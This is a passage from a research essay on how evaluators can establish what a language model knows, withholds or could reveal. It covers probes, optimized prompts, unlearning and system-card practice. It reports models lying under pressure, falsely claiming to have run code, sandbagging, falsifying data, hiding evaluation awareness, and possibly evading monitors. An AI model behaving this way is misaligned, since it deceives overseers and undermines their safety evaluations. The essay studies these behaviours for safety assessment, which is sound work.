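Dhar and colleagues' results support making limited comparisons despite widespread DIF. They selected half of the questions using difficulties estimated in one language and could still rank models well in another. For models left out of the estimation, the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.95 in mathematics and 0.88 on MMLU. It can therefore be sound to claim that one model beats another in Swahili, even if the scores don't support a claim that it lost exactly 12 points in translation.

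Sühr and colleagues note, however, that rankings are stable across test sets only when the models have the same training data. Rankings also can't show that a model no longer has some knowledge, since the unlearned model could rank below the original and still know a great deal. A developer who wants to show that needs an absolute measure of what the model knows, and partial invariance helps provide one only if unlearning didn't affect the anchor facts.

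*To Check or Not to Check?* also argues that invariance isn't necessary, because items may legitimately work differently in different groups. This is reasonable when the difference is part of what researchers want to study. If a model can recall a treaty's date in French but not in English, that difference is a finding about the model, and removing the question to achieve invariance would hide it.

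### Choosing groups and fixing the scale

Meredith pointed out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not between age groups within each sex. Similarly, a probe may be invariant between a model before and after fine-tuning when tested on all biographies, but not when tested only on those of obscure people or chemists. No study can test every division, so it makes sense to test the groups that the claim is about, such as virology questions if the claim is that a model has lost its knowledge of virology.

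It is also unclear whether a language model is one test-taker or a population. Sampling GPT-4 a hundred times and giving it a hundred personas both treat it as a population, but they produce different kinds of variation. Using facts as the cases avoids this choice when the question is what one model knows.

A deeper problem is that the scores don't determine the scale of $\eta$, since doubling every loading and halving every value of $\eta$ leaves them unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the unit by convention, often by setting one trusted item's loading to 1 in every group. But with language models, the dispute is about which method to trust. Suppose that after unlearning, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements falls from 2.0 to 0.5 for a direct query and from 2.0 to 1.8 for a probe. Two accounts fit these numbers exactly. If the probe is the reference, the model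 kept 90% of its knowledge, and the query's loading fell to 28% of its old value. If the query is the reference, the model kept 25% of its knowledge, and the probe became 3.6 times as sensitive.

Leitgöb and colleagues describe a technique called *alignment*, which assumes that most parameters are the same across groups and looks for the few exceptions. Here, which parameters are in the majority would depend on how many versions of each method the researcher included. With five wordings of the direct query and one probe, alignment would treat the probe as the exception.

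Other evidence can make one account more plausible. Unlearning seems unlikely to make a probe more than three times as sensitive, whereas training a model not to answer could easily weaken the query. Researchers can test this directly by planting facts in a model and then training it only to suppress the answers, as Deeb and Roger did with invented birth years. They can then see which method's gap shrinks while the knowledge stays in place. The result applies to facts from the original training only if both methods respond to them as they do to planted facts, which is uncertain because planted facts seem easier to remove.

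## Deciding which evidence supports a safety claim

A developer has to decide whether to release a model using the results it has, before researchers have settled what every probe and optimized prompt measures. How much each result should count depends on the safety claim. For example, a positive probe result can refute the claim that a model lacks some hazardous knowledge, yet provide almost no evidence about whether people could extract that knowledge by chatting with the model.

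### Claiming that hazardous knowledge is absent

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949, and in which a developer trains the same model and applies the same unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if nobody could tell from the final parameters which world a model came from. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

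where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ stands for the parameters before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ for the parameters after it. $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

Nobody can check this directly on a real model, so evaluators try to refute it. Every method is relevant because the fact could surface in an ordinary answer, under an optimized prompt, in the internal states or after retraining on other facts. Retraining is especially important because it can bring out facts that a probe misses. Deeb and Roger point to RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's internal states when a prompt concerns a hazardous topic. Probes did poorly on RMU models, but adversarial prompts still got answers out of them.

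Each method needs controls on facts that the model demonstrably knows and on facts that it can't know. The result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries to recover the knowledge. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that other researchers had modified to resist harmful fine-tuning, and recovered as much accuracy as they got from the original model. They had tried a wider range of training settings than usual, and an evaluator who tried fewer might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

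If one method detects the knowledge in a well-controlled test, the developer can't claim that the model lacks it, even if the other methods find nothing. The developer can then claim only that the knowledge is hard to extract. Deeb and Roger accept that this may be enough for safety, but they warn that evaluators have tended to overestimate how well models resist adversarial prompts.

### What users could obtain

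Users who can only send a model text can reword questions, add worked examples, sample many replies and run an evolutionary prompt search. Users who have the weights can also optimize soft prompts, alter internal states and retrain the model. So once a developer publishes the weights, claiming that users can't obtain some knowledge from the model is nearly as strong as claiming that the model lacks it.

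A safety claim about users who can only enter text needs evidence from text prompts. A soft prompt may show that a fact can be elicited, but users can't type its vectors into a chat window. A written prompt counts even if an evaluator needed the model's weights to find it, because anyone can copy it afterwards. Whether a text method counts also depends on the interface. Cywiński and colleagues drew out secrets by writing the beginning of the model's reply, which users can do only where the interface allows it.

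Evaluators also have to test the product that people will use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. A probe on the shared model would give the same result for both products, even though their users may get very different answers.

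The main controls are checking that the prompt doesn't contain the answer and counting wrong answers. The second matters because someone who can't tell which reply is correct gains little from one right answer among ten confident wrong ones.

If a direct query fails but an optimized prompt succeeds, users could obtain the fact with similar effort, so the evaluator should report how many prompts they tried and how many labelled facts guided the search. If only a probe succeeds, the conclusion about what users can obtain through text doesn't change, but the evaluator has a reason to search longer for a prompt that works. A developer who plans to publish the weights has a reason to wait until someone has tried retraining the model.

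### What a model knows but does not say

This claim requires evidence that the model knows something and that it withholds it. Sometimes the model's outputs provide both. The MASK benchmark elicits a model's belief and then pressures the model to contradict it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself more often than other recent Claude models. When steered by a system prompt, it would write that the moon landing was faked, even after recognizing in its reasoning that this was false.

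If the fact never appears in the outputs, the evidence has to come from internal states. Anthropic examined a model's internal states with a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns each state into a written explanation. In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively in its test runs, although the model could not run code. The explanations of its states at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

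The conversation already shows that the model ran nothing, so the explanation may reflect that text rather than knowledge the model didn't state. A useful control would be to give another language model the text alone and ask what is wrong with the claim. If it gives the same explanation, the internal reading adds little.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and to leave the subject of testing out of its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each case. They then tried to predict it from the model's earlier internal states, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate states into words, and a model trained to answer questions about the states. None of these methods predicted it reliably.

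That should lower confidence in internal readings, but the sign is an imperfect label. In one condition, it appeared on 99.7% of MMLU questions, 5.0% of requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench and 14.8% of conversations with real users, so the model may have been marking exam-style questions more than tests in general. Donnelly and colleagues also built every method on the original model, so a probe's direction may no longer fit the model after retraining.

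When a probe succeeds but the model's answers fail, the disagreement supports the safety claim only if it remains after easier checks, starting with reading the replies and measuring the logit margin.

### Which of two models knows more

Comparing models requires the same questions, the same search budget and some check that equal scores reflect equal knowledge. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on AA-Omniscience, a test covering 41 topics without web access. It also gave more wrong answers, because it declined fewer questions. Its score for correct answers minus wrong ones was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though the difference was within the margin of error. The extra correct answers may come entirely from guessing more often.

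Two methods can rank models in opposite orders. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute of whether Claude models recognize evaluations. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 mentioned evaluation unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would conclude that the newer model recognized fewer tests. The later question may have prompted some of the recognition, so the answers don't settle what the models had noticed before they were asked.

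Averaging two opposite rankings would hide the most interesting result. It is better to report that one model states more and the other reveals more when asked, without claiming that either knows more overall.

### Why presence is easier to show than absence

Several weak negative results can't establish that a model lacks some knowledge, though one well-controlled positive result can refute that claim. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal argument based on which inputs a model can tell apart. If a strong model can distinguish every pair of inputs that a weak model can, it can give the weak model's answer to every question, and no test of behaviour will reveal the difference. The weak model can't imitate the strong one in the same way, because it gives the same answer to any two questions it can't tell apart. If those questions have no correct answer in common,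 at least one of its answers is wrong.

Probes have a similar limitation. If a probe's scores for two inputs differ, the model's internal states must differ too, but the states may also differ when the scores are equal, in a way the probe doesn't detect. Mahran also shows that adding a monitor helps only if it separates cases that the existing monitors do not, so ten similar probes may be little better than one.

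The proof is about certainty, and it assumes that the strong model can imitate the weak one perfectly. Real models may not be able to do this, and most failures to answer probably have nothing to do with imitation. A negative result from a sensitive method still lowers the probability that the model knows a fact. But repeated negative results soon stop adding evidence if the tests all miss the same facts.

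Suppose a model has stored 300 of 1,000 hazardous facts, and training has suppressed 60 of them so strongly that no text prompt brings them out. If a prompt search elicited the other 240, 760 facts would remain unelicited, and the model would still know 60 of those, or about 8%. More prompts can't lower that figure, but retraining the model might if it brings out some of the 60.

It is easier to show that a model lacks knowledge by looking at how it was trained than by testing it. A model can't know the random birth years that Deeb and Roger invented unless someone trains it on them. But developers can rarely make that argument about hazardous facts, which may appear in many places in the training data.

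One objection to the asymmetry is that enough searching always finds a positive result, which would make every model seem to know almost everything. If each search has a 10% chance of finding the right answer by luck, 20 independent searches have an 88% chance of finding it at least once.

Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the search budget and the controls in advance. They might allow 20 searches for each of 200 hazardous facts and 200 invented facts whose answers are equally easy to guess. If the searches succeed on 90% of the hazardous facts and 88% of the invented ones, the successes are no evidence of knowledge. If the searches instead succeed on 30 of the hazardous facts and 8 of the invented ones, the difference of 11 percentage points is nearly four times its standard error. The model has almost certainly kept some of the knowledge, though about 8 of the 30 successes may be luck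 and evaluators can't tell which.

A fixed search budget also limits what a negative result can show, because attackers may search longer. The budget should therefore match the effort expected from the people the claim is about.

### When a probe and a prompt conflict

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator starts with a 30% probability that a model knows a certain hazardous fact. A probe gives a positive result. The probe detects 90% of known facts (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 20% of unknown ones (its *false-positive rate*). An optimized prompt with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% gives a negative result.

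Imagine 1,000 facts like this one, of which the model knows 300. If the two methods' errors are independent, a positive probe and a negative prompt will occur together for 300 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 108 known facts and 700 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 126 unknown ones. The probability that the model knows the fact is therefore

$$\frac{108}{108+126}\approx 0.46$$

The probe alone would have raised the probability from 30% to 66%. The prompt's failure lowers it to 46%, which is still above 30% because the prompt misses 40% of known facts.

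The calculation changes if the evaluator trained the probe and optimized the prompt on the same labelled facts. The same cues may then mislead both methods, or both may miss the facts least like the training examples. The table shows what happens if one type of error overlaps as much as the stated rates allow while the other stays independent.

| Probe | Prompt | All errors independent | Shared false positives | Shared misses |
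|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 92% | 70% | 93% |
| Positive | Negative | 46% | 61% | 42% |
| Negative | Negative | 2% | 2% | 6% |

Shared false positives make agreement between the probe and the prompt much less convincing, lowering the probability after two positives from 92% to 70%. But they raise the probability when only the probe is positive. A cue that misled the probe would often have misled the prompt too, so the prompt's negative result makes such a cue a less likely explanation for the probe's positive one.

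The evaluator can't tell which column applies from the four error rates alone, and has to run both methods on the same known and unknown facts and count how often each combination of results occurs.

The error rates may also be wrong for hazardous facts. If the model tends to refuse questions about them, the prompt's sensitivity might be 20% instead of 60%. The probability that the model knows the fact would then be 63%, assuming independent errors. Both 46% and 63% are far too high to support a claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but either could justify further testing before release.

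### What developers and outside evaluators do

System cards mostly measure hazardous knowledge through behaviour, so they have to account for refusals. For several biological tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier *helpful-only* version without the safeguards against harmful requests. This version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

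OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a second score that counts refusals as correct. OpenAI uses probes to identify the refusals. The table compares both scores with thresholds based on how well human experts did.

| Biological test | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
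| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the result only for tacit knowledge. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, and counting refusals and incomplete answers as correct adds 16 more. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound on performance. It does bound the effect of refusals, but not the model's knowledge. If the model knows a fact but answers wrongly because of how the question is worded, both scores count the fact as unknown. OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in the card that its evaluations give only a lower bound on capabilities, and that more prompting or fine-tuning could reveal further ones.

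For the highest level of biological risk, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only model. In predicting how mutations change a protein's function, that model scored 0.35 and Astra scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. In predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only model scored 0.45 and Astra scored 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals therefore don't seem to explain why Astra fell short. But these tasks measure skill at prediction as well as stored facts, and OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary.

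OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes act as if a model has a capability when they can't show that it doesn't. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. OpenAI later confirmed in the system card that Astra had reached that level. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons, though it admits that it is hard to be fully confident of this. Given the asymmetry, this is the sensible default, although it can restrict harmless uses if the model turns out to lack the capability.

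A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. Anthropic had a language model grade 500 transcripts from biological tests and 300 from cyber tests for signs of this, and no transcript scored above 1 out of 10. With no cases in 500, the rate in the biological tests is probably below 0.6%, but this estimate covers only sandbagging that the grader could recognize from the text. OpenAI concluded from its own experiments that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

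Outside evaluators have been cautious about similar negative results. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring but did not test whether Astra evades it, so it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

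Developers have also begun to report internal evidence about whole sets of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a score from 1 to 10 in the system card for Mythos 5.2. A score of at least 6 means that internal readings link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share of audit transcripts with such a score rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. In the essay, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a judge's reading of internal states can't replace an intervention. Anthropic could suppress the awareness in those states, run the same scenarios again and report how often the model's choices change.

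### Whether to rely on behaviour alone

The main argument for relying on behaviour is that a model can help text users only through its outputs. Other people can also repeat a behavioural test without access to the weights. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues noted that outside auditors generally could not examine models' internal states before release. Internal methods also have a mixed record. They failed to predict the sign in Donnelly and colleagues' study, and output-based methods worked best for all three kinds of secret when Cywiński and colleagues asked models for them directly.

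Behavioural tests can't expose a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one. Mahran argues that a safety case based on behaviour alone therefore has to assume that the model cooperates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states a related assumption as a separate claim, arguing that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. Stating the assumption lets critics challenge it, but more behavioural tests of the same type will do little to support it.

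Internal evidence can help because it gives the evaluator another source to compare with the outputs. Mahran considers a model that controls one source, such as its written reasoning, while the others remain accurate. If the evaluator checks all the sources against each other, the model can hide only what every other source misses. This protection depends on the internal readout staying outside the model's control, and optimizing a model against the readout can make the readout unreliable.

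Claims about what users can get from a model through text should therefore be decided by its behaviour. Claims that a model lacks knowledge or is concealing it should also take account of internal evidence, because that evidence is the most likely to contradict the outputs. A probe with measured error rates on comparable facts should change the estimate, as in the invented example. If a readout has not been validated in this way, a positive result is a reason to run more tests, and a negative result should not reassure anyone.

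### A reporting checklist

The Norwegian research organization Simula reviewed system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Readers who want to verify a claim about a model's knowledge need the following information:

1. The exact claim, including the model version, the set of facts and whether it concerns text users or people who hold the weights.
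2. Which safeguards were active, and how the scores differ without them.
3. The wordings, answer formats, search budget and stopping rule, with a note of anything the evaluators changed after seeing results.
4. The labelled facts behind each probe and optimized prompt, any overlap between them, and how the evaluators kept related facts out of the test set.
5. Each method's results on facts the model demonstrably knows and on facts it can't know.
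6. Separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers, refusals and replies with no answer.
7. Every method's result for each fact, including methods that failed. If the facts are too hazardous to publish, a table of how often each combination of results occurred is enough.
8. Uncertainty estimates that treat related facts as a group, such as all the questions about one virus.
9. For comparisons between models or versions, the evidence that equal scores mean equal knowledge.
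10. The assumptions behind the verdict, such as that the model was trying to answer, and the result that would have reversed it.
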